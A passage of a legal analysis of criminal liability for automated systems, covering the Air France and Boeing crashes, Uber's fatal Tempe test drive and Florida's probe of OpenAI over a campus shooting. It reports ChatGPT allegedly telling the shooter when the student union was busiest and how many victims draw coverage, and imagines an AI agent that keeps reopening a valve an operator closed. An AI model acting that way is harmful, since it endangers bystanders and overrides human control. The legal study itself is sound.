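French criminal law has applied to companies since the 1990s. According to a student textbook, *Le droit pénal en cartes mentales*, a company is liable only if one of its organs or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. An organ is a body such as the board, or an officer with power to run the company.

The first condition resembles the English identification doctrine, but the French rule on indirect causes makes it much easier to meet. Under *Code pénal, article 121-3* (2017), an individual who did not directly cause the harm, but helped create the situation that allowed it or failed to take steps to prevent it, is guilty only if they

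- deliberately broke a specific safety duty laid down by law or regulation, or
- committed a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk they could not have been unaware of.

This 2000 protection covers only human beings. A company can be guilty of involuntary homicide through ordinary negligence, even if it contributed to the death only indirectly. It can therefore be convicted for an executive's carelessness that was too slight to convict the executive. Under the old English rule, the company would have been acquitted along with the executive.

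Prosecutors still have to prove that the negligence caused the death, and the link has to be certain. The outcome of the Air France case depended mainly on this requirement.

### Acquitted in 2023, convicted in 2026

Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019. The victims' families and pilots' unions appealed, and in May 2021 an appeal court ordered both companies to stand trial. At the end of the nine-week trial in 2022, even the prosecutors thought there was not enough evidence to establish blame, according to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023).

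The trial court found Airbus and Air France negligent but acquitted both in April 2023. The judge held that "a probable causal link isn't sufficient" for a conviction. The court found that Airbus should have replaced the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and should have noticed a wider pattern by combining different airlines' reports. Firstpost's *France* reported that the court also criticised Airbus for withholding information from airlines. The court criticised Air France for how it had told its pilots about the probes.

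Prosecutors appealed, and this time they asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) found both companies guilty of the involuntary homicide of everyone on board. In its own summary of the judgment, the Cour d'appel de Paris listed four faults by Airbus:

- **The cockpit display.** A general message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds would have let the crew respond correctly. Airbus should have added one after the first incidents in which all three probes failed.
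- **The stall procedure.** Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident. Experts thought the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
- **The severity rating.** Airbus classed the loss of speed readings as "major" when it should have been "hazardous". The lower rating kept the European regulator from ordering changes to procedures and training, and kept the aircraft in service.
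- **The information for airlines.** Airbus had the means to warn airlines, and through them their pilots, but its silence and delays held up decisions about training.

The court found Air France at fault for not properly training its crews to deal with iced probes. It also faulted the airline for making poor use of its pilots' reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009, so the warnings did not reach other crews in a useful form.

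All six faults concern what the pilots, or those responsible for preparing them, had been told or taught. They do not include the failure to replace the probes sooner, which the trial court had counted against Airbus. Airbus was therefore convicted more for leaving pilots unprepared for sensor failure than for building an aircraft whose sensors could fail.

### Why pilot error was no defence in Paris

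Airbus argued that the pilots' mistakes were the sole cause of the accident and had broken the chain of causation. The court replied that the faults it had found ruled out this argument. If a company's negligence leaves pilots confused and untrained, it also causes their confused response. According to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*, the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

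That goes further than the accident investigators did. The BEA counted the pilots' control inputs and their failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash. But a company can be criminally responsible for a death without being the only cause of it, so the convictions could stand even if the pilots share the blame.

The weaker part of the judgment is its finding that each fault had *certainly* contributed to the deaths. Nobody can know exactly what two frightened pilots would have done with better information. They failed to respond to a loud warning for nearly a minute, so one more message might have made no difference. But the missing message would have appeared before they lost control and told them what was wrong, and better training might have helped them understand the stall warning. The court also required only that each fault contributed to the situation that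 allowed the deaths, which is easier to establish with certainty than that the passengers would have lived without that fault.

The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. That is a few minutes' revenue for either company, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases. Airbus (2026) said the judgment contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Air France said its criminal liability "had previously been ruled out twice", according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

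The Court of Cassation reviews points of law and does not rehear the evidence, but it can send a case back for another full trial. It does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the convictions are not final. Causation is one obvious ground for the companies to challenge. They might also challenge whether the faults were tied to an organ or representative of each company, as the law requires, since the appeal court's summary describes each fault as the company's and names no executive.

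### Software that kept pushing the nose down

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on one sensor at a time and automatically lowered the nose when that sensor indicated it was too high. On two flights, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, as McGraw Hill's *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case* (2026) describes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

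The A330's automation stopped working and left the pilots to fly, whereas MCAS kept working and overpowered the 737 MAX's pilots. But missing information was central to both cases. JURIST's *DOJ announces multi-billion dollar settlement with Boeing* (2021) reports allegations that Boeing left essential details of MCAS out of its manuals and training materials. The Fifth Circuit's later decision in the case, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), attributed both MAX crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to the system.

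### Why prosecutors charged fraud

In January 2021 federal prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, an offence whose victim was the government. They alleged that Boeing had dishonestly obstructed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much extra training pilots needed before they could fly the new model. In a January 2017 email quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Information* (2021), a Boeing employee asked the FAA to "delete MCAS" from its report because the system operated "way outside the normal operating envelope". That July the finished report was emailed to at least two airlines.

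To prove this charge, prosecutors had to show an agreement to deceive the FAA and an act that carried it out. They did not have to prove that anyone died or that better training would have saved the passengers.

Prosecutors could prove from emails that Boeing employees had misled the FAA, and Boeing admitted it. A homicide charge would have been much harder. Most American homicide law is state law, and these deaths happened abroad, on foreign airlines. Under respondeat superior, prosecutors would also have had to show that an employee was guilty of homicide. The employees who misled the FAA may have wanted only to avoid costly training requirements, which isn't the same as knowingly risking hundreds of lives.

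In October 2022 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the conspiracy had "directly and proximately harmed" the relatives who brought the claim, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The ruling gave them the rights of crime victims, such as a right to confer with prosecutors. It shows that a judge could link a lie told to a regulator to deaths abroad, though it did not convict Boeing of killing anyone.

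### How the case against Boeing ended

Prosecutors filed the charge together with a deferred prosecution agreement worth more than $2.5 billion. AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) divides this into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, which was less than a tenth of the total. According to PubKGroup, prosecutors thought that specific individuals were responsible for the misconduct and that it was not widespread, so they did not demand an independent monitor.

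Prosecutors tried only one individual, Mark Forkner, a former Boeing technical pilot accused of misleading the FAA. The government had earlier played down Boeing's wider culture in order to settle with the company. Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for failures across Boeing, and a jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022.

Forkner's acquittal did not clear Boeing. The two cases involved different charges, the government alleged that two employees had misled the FAA, and Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But the acquittal illustrates a weakness in blaming a company's crime on a few employees, because jurors may think the defendant is being punished for much more than his own conduct.

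In May 2024 the government found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025 the government instead signed a non-prosecution agreement and asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion and could choose its own compliance consultant, according to Fortune (2025).

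O'Connor granted the dismissal in November 2025 while sharply criticizing it. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious" because it had a signed confession to every element of the crime. He also agreed with the objecting families that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. But he held that a judge cannot refuse a dismissal just because he thinks it unwise, and that the decision belongs to the government unless the prosecutor has acted in bad faith.

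The families lost their appeal in March 2026. One of their lawyers complained in Reason (2026) that the same appeals court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it had come too late. In May the court refused to rehear the case, and its decision took effect in June. The government can still revive the charge if Boeing breaches the new agreement.

Compensation has continued separately. In August 2026, a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). In September, payments were about to begin from a $444.5 million fund for the estates of all 346 victims (Ryan, 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*).

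### What would have happened if the cases had swapped countries

French prosecutors had to prove carelessness and a definite link to the deaths, but they did not have to prove dishonesty, as American prosecutors did. The American charge required no link to the deaths. If the Airbus case had happened in the United States, the federal fraud charge used against Boeing would probably not have applied, because none of the faults the Paris court found required a lie and underestimating a danger in good faith is not fraud.

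The Boeing case would probably have suited French law quite well. Airbus could at least argue that the A330 remained flyable and that the pilots crashed it, whereas MCAS itself was pushing the 737 MAX towards the ground. Prosecutors could have alleged that Boeing was negligent in relying on one sensor and leaving details of the system out of the manuals, and they would not have had to prove that anyone meant to deceive the FAA. They would still have needed jurisdiction and proof that the negligence was a certain cause of the deaths.

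The size of the penalties did not match the seriousness of the offences. Air France and Airbus were fined €225,000 each after being convicted of killing 228 people, while Boeing, which admitted only to deceiving a regulator, agreed to a penalty roughly a thousand times larger.

### When an AI hands control to someone who cannot recover

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that controls the pressure in a chemical plant's reactor. It works well for months. One night a sensor fails, and the agent returns control to the only operator on duty. His screen fills with alarms, but none shows that a sensor has failed. He opens the wrong valve, and an explosion kills a colleague.

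The reasoning in the Paris judgment applies fairly directly here. The developer is in Airbus's position, and investigators would want to know whether the agent could have explained why it was handing over control, whether the developer had provided a recovery procedure, how seriously the developer had rated this failure, and whether it had told this plant about similar failures elsewhere. The plant's owner is in Air France's position and would have to explain how it trained its operators and what it did with their earlier reports.

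In France, either company could be criminally liable for ordinary negligence by one of its organs or representatives, if that negligence certainly contributed to the death. An engineer who designed the alarm screen would be much less likely to be liable, because he contributed only indirectly and might not have known of any grave risk.

The developer would be harder to convict in England, where its duty of care to the dead worker is unsettled and the 2007 Act requires a gross breach. The Airbus facts might not meet that standard, because Europe's aviation regulator had reviewed the icing incidents before the crash and decided not to make new probes compulsory. A developer could similarly argue that its breach was not gross if regulators and competitors had accepted the same handover design.

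Blaming the operator would probably not work as a defence in England either, at least if the operator had been badly informed. Under *Kennedy*, only an informed choice breaks the chain of causation, and an operator who doesn't know what has failed is not making an informed choice.

American prosecutors could try a state charge of manslaughter or negligent homicide. They could bring the kind of fraud charge used against Boeing only if the developer had dishonestly obstructed a federal agency, for instance by hiding a known handover fault from a regulator reviewing the system. A developer that sells the agent without federal review, and says nothing to any agency about the fault, may not have defrauded any agency. Prosecutors would then have to rely on homicide law, under which they would have struggled against Boeing.

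Causation also depends on whether anyone could have recovered control. The crew could still have saved the A330 at 35,000 feet, so better information and training might have changed the outcome. If the agent hands control to an operator two seconds before the explosion, training would not help, and a charge based on poor training should fail. Prosecutors would have to challenge the earlier decision to rely on a human, by asking why the agent was not designed to shut the reactor down safely. A contract warning that an operator must always be ready to take over would be a weak defense if the developer's own tests showed that nobody could react in time.

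Those tests could help prosecutors with the problem that divided the French courts. Twenty trained operators could go through the same handover in a plant simulator, once with the original alarms and once with a clear message. If nearly all failed with the original alarms and succeeded with the clear message, the missing message would look like a real cause of the death. If most failed both times, the defence would have good evidence that the missing message made no difference. The test could not establish what the operator on duty would have done, but it would be better evidence than an expert's guess.

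An agent could also fail as MCAS did, by continuing to act after the operator has tried to overrule it. If the agent kept reopening a valve that the operator had closed, the operator's mistakes would matter much less. A developer that had left this behaviour out of the manual would be in a worse position than Airbus, because it would have known that its system could override the operator and chosen not to tell him.

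The crews of both 737 MAX flights and of Air France 447 died with their passengers, so prosecutors never had to decide whether to charge them. The plant operator survived and would probably be the easiest person to charge, as the safety driver was after Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe.

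## Uber's fatal test drive in Tempe: the driver was charged and the company was not

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by an automated car. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide but saw no case against Uber, which had developed the driving system and decided how to test it. Arizona law makes it harder to convict a company of a serious crime than the federal rule does, but an Arizona jury had already convicted a sewage company of homicide.

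### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame.

Shortly before 10 p.m., a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 miles an hour along a dry, lit road. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across it, well away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

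| Seconds before impact | How the software classed Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as moving along the next lane |
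| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Detected an imminent collision and held off braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although test drivers routinely met jaywalkers and trained for them.

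Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software waited one second before braking hard in an emergency. The delay gave the software time to check the danger and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. If braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the crash, the car would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which Uber disabled in self-driving mode. Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other, and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 ways Herzberg might have walked, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar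 results with a real car and a dummy. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had found a way to run both systems together.

### What Vasquez was doing

Vasquez could have prevented the crash even though the software did not. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time. Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

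Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed that she had not. Her lawyers later said she had been looking at Uber's staff messaging program on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). If a jury had believed this, Uber's working practices would have become a much bigger part of her defence.

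The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also found that Uber's poor safety culture had contributed. The division that tested the cars had more than 1,000 employees and no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut each test car's crew from two people to one so it could run more cars. A camera filmed each driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched Vasquez's footage, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

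### Why only Vasquez faced a charge

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber, so they asked Yavapai County to decide on charges. In March 2019 its county attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons. Her letter came eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, though she may have seen much of the same evidence. Clearing Uber removed the conflict of interest, and she sent the case back to Maricopa County and advised prosecutors there to have an expert work out what the driver could have seen.

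Maricopa prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reported. The court could reclassify her felony as a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that a death was bound to happen once Uber put her in the car alone. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

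Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona requires recklessness, a more blameworthy state of mind than the criminal negligence required for negligent homicide. But endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death, so she avoided a conviction for killing Herzberg. The plea also meant that no jury had to consider how far Uber was responsible.

### When is an Arizona company guilty of homicide?

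Arizona's rule is stricter than respondeat superior and close to the Model Penal Code's. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, an ordinary employee's crime counts as the company's only if it is a minor offence or if the statute defining it makes companies liable. For a felony such as negligent homicide, prosecutors will normally have to prove that

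- the company failed to carry out a specific duty imposed by law, or
- its directors or a "high managerial agent" engaged in, authorised or "recklessly tolerated" the criminal conduct.

A high managerial agent is an officer of the company or someone with comparable authority over its policies. Vasquez was clearly not one, so her guilt alone would not have been enough to convict Uber.

The sewage case shows how prosecutors can meet this test. In October 2001 James Gamble, who worked for Far West Water & Sewer, climbed into an underground tank while sewage was flowing into it. Gas overcame him and he died, as did a contractor's employee who tried to rescue him. Far West had no rescue equipment and had not trained its crews in the dangers of the tanks. Its president and the head of its sewage division knew that the gas could kill. About six months earlier, a consultant had told them what safety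 law required. The president told investigators that he had never taken the time to create the required programme.

The jury acquitted Far West of manslaughter but convicted it of the negligent homicide of Gamble and of four other felonies. The trial court imposed $1.77 million in fines and penalties. Arizona's Court of Appeals upheld the convictions in *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (2010), in an opinion by Weisberg. In a separate appeal, *State v. Weidman*, Weisberg also upheld the company president's convictions for two negligent homicides.

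Two parts of the Far West judgment would have helped a prosecutor who wanted to charge Uber. The head of the sewage division counted as a high managerial agent because he helped set the policy on entering tanks, so Uber's head of operations might have counted too. The court also rejected the argument that a forewoman had broken the chain of causation by turning on the pumps. Far West had never trained her, so it was foreseeable that she would do something dangerous.

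Vasquez had at least three weeks of training, and Uber prohibited drivers from using phones, but her distraction was still foreseeable. Uber seldom checked for phone use, yet it caught 18 drivers breaking the rule between April 2017 and February 2018, which suggests that many others were doing the same. It removed the second crew member midway through that period.

### Was Polk right about Uber?

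In *The Reckless Tolerance of Unsafe Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Stamp (2024) argues that prosecutors should have charged Uber with negligent homicide. She cites the company's flawed technology, its "non-existent safety culture", and the support among Arizona's legislators and courts for convicting companies of this crime. She also worries that prosecutors are becoming less likely to bring such charges against large technology companies.

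The best evidence of reckless toleration would be a warning that a senior manager read and ignored, and there may have been one. Gizmodo's *The Deadly Recklessness of the Self-Driving Car Industry* describes an email, obtained by another news outlet, according to which Uber's executives had disregarded detailed warnings from the company's safety team. Even without such a warning, prosecutors could have argued that a high managerial agent personally committed negligent homicide through decisions about how to run the tests. They would then have had to prove only that the manager grossly failed to notice the risk, as the prosecutors of Far West did for Gamble's death.

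There is a reasonable case for Polk's decision, though. In *Autonomous driving, accidents and fatalities…where does responsibility lie?*, Morgan thought it unlikely that any Uber employee except the driver had committed a crime. Far West had ignored detailed safety regulations, whereas Uber faced almost no Arizona rules for testing automated cars with a driver on board. Uber had technical reasons for disabling Volvo's automatic braking and delaying its own. It had dismissed nine of the 18 drivers it caught with phones and retrained the rest, so it could say that it enforced its rule against using them. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that the NTSB counted involved a self-driving Uber hitting a pedestrian.

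Prosecutors would also have had to connect the bad decisions to a particular manager. One person may have approved the braking delay, another the smaller crews and a third the lack of camera checks. The danger came from the combination, because each decision made the car more dependent on a single person who was likely to stop paying attention. Unlike Canada's section 22.1, Arizona's rule has no provision for adding several managers' faults together.

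Declining to prosecute was therefore defensible, but "no basis" seems too strong. If one senior manager knew about the phone violations and approved the smaller crews without increasing the camera checks, a jury could reasonably have found criminal negligence. Britain's 2007 Act would have suited the case better, because prosecutors could have relied on how senior management organised the tests as a whole.

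### Kevin Aziz Riad and other users

Vasquez was working for Uber, but someone who uses automation privately can face similar charges. In December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in the Los Angeles area when it ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged him with vehicular manslaughter in what Newsday describes as probably the first felony case against a driver using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest, and a judge sentenced him to probation in 2023.

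Riad's legal position was simpler than Vasquez's. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the person at the wheel has to watch the road constantly and is still legally the driver. Riad could not say that an employer had given him an impossible job, or that he had handed the driving over to Tesla. He could argue that the system's good performance had made him overconfident, and the NTSB had already found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes. That argument might reduce a sentence, but it is a weak defence if the driver knew he had to keep watching.

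Most people who use AI agents are not driving, and often nobody expects them to watch every step. Unless a statute protects them, as some now do for people in automated cars, their guilt will depend on what they asked for and what they knew. Suppose a landlord lets an agent control the gas boilers in a block of flats and tells it to cut the fuel bill. If the agent disables a ventilation fan without warning and a tenant dies of carbon monoxide poisoning, the landlord has a good defence, provided he set up the agent as its maker instructed. If two tenants had already complained of headaches and he told the agent to carry on, he could well be guilty of manslaughter, because he could recognise that danger without understanding how the agent worked.

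### Does the nearest human take the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the pattern behind cases like Vasquez's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology and its designers. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447.

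Research on attention supports part of her argument. The NTSB cites studies in which people monitored automated systems badly, and did worse when the systems rarely failed. It calls this automation complacency. Someone supervising a car that drives well for weeks therefore comes to think that watching is unnecessary. An article on Visual Expert, a website about human perception and accidents, calls it astonishing that the NTSB accepted this research and still named Vasquez's failure as the probable cause. That criticism is a little unfair, because the NTSB also listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency as a contributing factor. Polk had already cleared Uber by the time the NTSB made that finding.

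Prosecutors can answer that Vasquez, like the gatekeeper in *Pittwood*, had accepted a duty to watch. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber had trained her for emergencies. Drivers can avoid using a phone even though nobody can concentrate on a road for hours without their mind wandering. On the earlier lap that evening, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same road, and the NTSB called this deliberate.

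Both arguments can be right. Vasquez was at fault for looking away, and Uber for relying so heavily on her to watch the road. Elish's argument is a good reason to investigate the company as thoroughly as the operator, but a weaker reason to acquit an operator who could have prevented the death by doing what she had agreed to do.

### When would someone supervising an AI agent be guilty?

No criminal court seems to have set out a test for people who supervise AI agents. The ordinary rules on omissions, causation and negligence suggest that prosecutors would have to show that the supervisor

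- had taken on the job of watching the agent, in circumstances where a failure could obviously kill someone,
- could have noticed and understood the problem in time,
- had a way of stopping the agent that worked, and
- failed because of something considerably worse than an ordinary lapse of attention.

Whether Vasquez, the car's supervisor, had enough time to react depends on what she was supposed to watch. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. If her only job had been to respond to the car's alarm, it would have been impossible, because the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had told her to watch the road, where she could have seen Herzberg several seconds earlier.

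In the earlier warehouse example, an AI agent directs the forklifts. A supervisor watches one forklift on a screen and has a stop button that works immediately. He plays a game on his phone for ten minutes, and in the last minute the forklift drives slowly towards a visitor and crushes her. He is in much the same position as Vasquez and could be guilty of homicide.

Now suppose he has to watch 40 forklifts, and one swerves toward the visitor a second before hitting her. He should not be guilty of homicide even if he was playing the same game, because careful watching would not have saved her. He might still be guilty of an offence that does not require a death, such as endangerment in Arizona or an employee's safety offence in Britain. Before treating the phone as proof of guilt, prosecutors should therefore test whether an attentive person could have stopped the forklift.

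Supervision can also be impossible when the agent works on a computer. If an employee has to approve 1,800 of an agent's actions an hour, she has two seconds for each. If one of those actions kills someone, her approval is poor evidence that she understood it. The danger may also be much less obvious than it is on a road. An agent that reschedules repairs for a gas company could postpone the one that would have prevented an explosion. If the person who approved the schedule knew only that a date had changed, *Rose* would help her in England.

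Supervisors can lose this defence if they hide the problem. A supervisor who knows he is too tired to watch a dangerous machine but carries on without telling anyone is like a driver who keeps going while falling asleep. If he instead tells his manager that he cannot keep up and she orders him to continue, his complaint is evidence in his favour and against her. In Arizona, the complaint could also help to convict the company if she was senior enough to set its policy on supervision.

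## Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI after a campus shooting

In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors accuse a student, Phoenix Ikner, of the killings, so the question for OpenAI is whether it was complicit by helping him. Complicity is usually harder to prove than negligence because a helper normally has to want the crime to succeed. As of early December 2026, news outlets had reported no charges against OpenAI or its employees.

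### The shooting and the chat logs

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire in and around FSU's student union in Tallahassee. He killed Robert Morales, the campus dining director, and Tiru Chabba, who worked for a catering company, and wounded five or six other people (accounts differ). Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder, according to Claims Journal (2026). Prosecutors intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*).

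More than 200 AI messages are in evidence in Ikner's case, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Prosecutors say he asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find the most people on campus. He also asked how many victims it takes to get media coverage, and his last question was about his shotgun's safety mechanism, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Florida pushes into 'uncharted' legal territory with OpenAI probe* (2026).

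Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI, and her *Complaint* (2026) quotes several of ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT said the student union was busiest on weekdays between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m., when the shooting took place, and gave rough numbers of victims that tend to attract national coverage. On the day of the attack, Ikner asked what would happen if there were a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT described the likely news coverage, vigils and political debate. Over several months, the chats had also covered suicide, extremist politics, earlier school shootings and his loneliness. Joshi argues that anyone who read the chats together would have realised he was planning an attack. She selected these passages to support her claim, so the full logs may give a different impression.

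OpenAI replies that ChatGPT did not encourage anything illegal and gave "factual responses" that anyone could have found in public sources. The company says it identified Ikner's account after the shooting and passed it to the police, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *ChatGPT lawsuit*.

The two civil complaints differ on which gun ChatGPT explained to Ikner just before the attack. Joshi says it was the shotgun, which then failed to fire, so Ikner fetched a handgun. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in its *Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT explained the handgun to him minutes beforehand. The difference could matter because instructions for a gun that never fired would have contributed little to the deaths.

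### What a helper has to intend

Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal if someone then commits or attempts it. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) explains that this makes a helper as guilty as the perpetrator. On this theory, OpenAI itself could be guilty of murder.

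Florida's standard jury instruction on aiding a crime requires that the defendant had a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and did or said something that was meant to help or encourage the crime and actually did.

Sheppard (2026), in *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?*, illustrates this with the 1967 California case *People v. Lauria*. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them the same as everyone else and had no stake in their business, so the court held that knowing about their work did not make him a party to it. Sheppard, who specialises in criminal defence, thinks AI developers would have a similar defence.

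But *Lauria* is of limited use to OpenAI. Prostitution was a minor offence, and the court left open whether a supplier who knew about a serious felony might be guilty on that knowledge alone. A developer that let its system keep answering a user when its staff knew he was about to shoot people could not safely rely on the case.

OpenAI has a better precedent in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The companies knew the group used their platforms, but they treated it like any other user and had no particular connection with the attack. OpenAI similarly describes ChatGPT as a general-purpose tool with hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is imperfect because Twitter carried other people's messages, whereas ChatGPT composed its own answers to Ikner's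 questions.

### "If ChatGPT were a person"

Uthmeier's best-known argument is that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Askins (2026), a survivor who sued OpenAI in July, opened her claim with this sentence. The comparison makes the chat logs sound damning, but it isn't enough to make a case against a company.

A person who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty only if they understood what he was planning and meant to help. A librarian who gave the same answers would be an accomplice to murder if she knew his plan and wanted him to succeed, but she would have committed no crime if she thought he was researching an essay on school shootings. Anyone who says ChatGPT would be guilty if it were a person is therefore assuming the guilty mind that prosecutors would have to prove.

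The other gap is between the chatbot and OpenAI. Uthmeier says there is "nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He is right, but respondeat superior still requires a guilty human. Sheppard would like courts to accept a "functional equivalent" of mens rea in software, as Abbott and Sarch suggested, but she agrees that current law does not recognize one.

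Prosecutors would do better to treat ChatGPT as the means by which people at OpenAI helped the shooter. They would then have to find someone at the company who intended to help.

### Whose knowledge would count?

There is no public sign of such a person. Joshi complains that OpenAI's system never flagged Ikner's chats for human review. This supports her claim that the company was negligent, but it would help OpenAI defend itself against a charge of complicity, because employees who had never seen the chats could hardly have intended the crime. Combining what different employees knew would not help prosecutors either if none of them knew anything about Ikner.

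OpenAI's staff knew more before a different shooting, in which eight people were killed in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account, and alarmed employees had considered telling the police. The company decided not to and banned the account, but the shooter opened another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town, according to ABC 17 News (2026).

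Even those facts would make a weak case for complicity, because failing to call the police is an omission and banning someone from a service hardly counts as helping them. The same facts would be better evidence of negligence, if OpenAI had a legal duty to act.

A company that never reads worrying chats is harder to convict than one that does, and the same is true of safety logs. Proving wilful blindness would not be enough for complicity, because it only replaces proof of knowledge, and prosecutors must also prove that the defendant wanted to help.

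A legal duty to monitor chats would address the problem more directly, but it would reduce privacy somewhat. Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar who thinks a prosecution would face a "tough road", asked Central Florida Public Media how far people want AI tools "making guesses about whether we might be using them to commit crimes".

### What the subpoena asks for

Uthmeier's office published a list of its demands to OpenAI. They make most sense as a search for someone who knew about the danger, or for a fault in how the company handled it.

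| What Florida demanded | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
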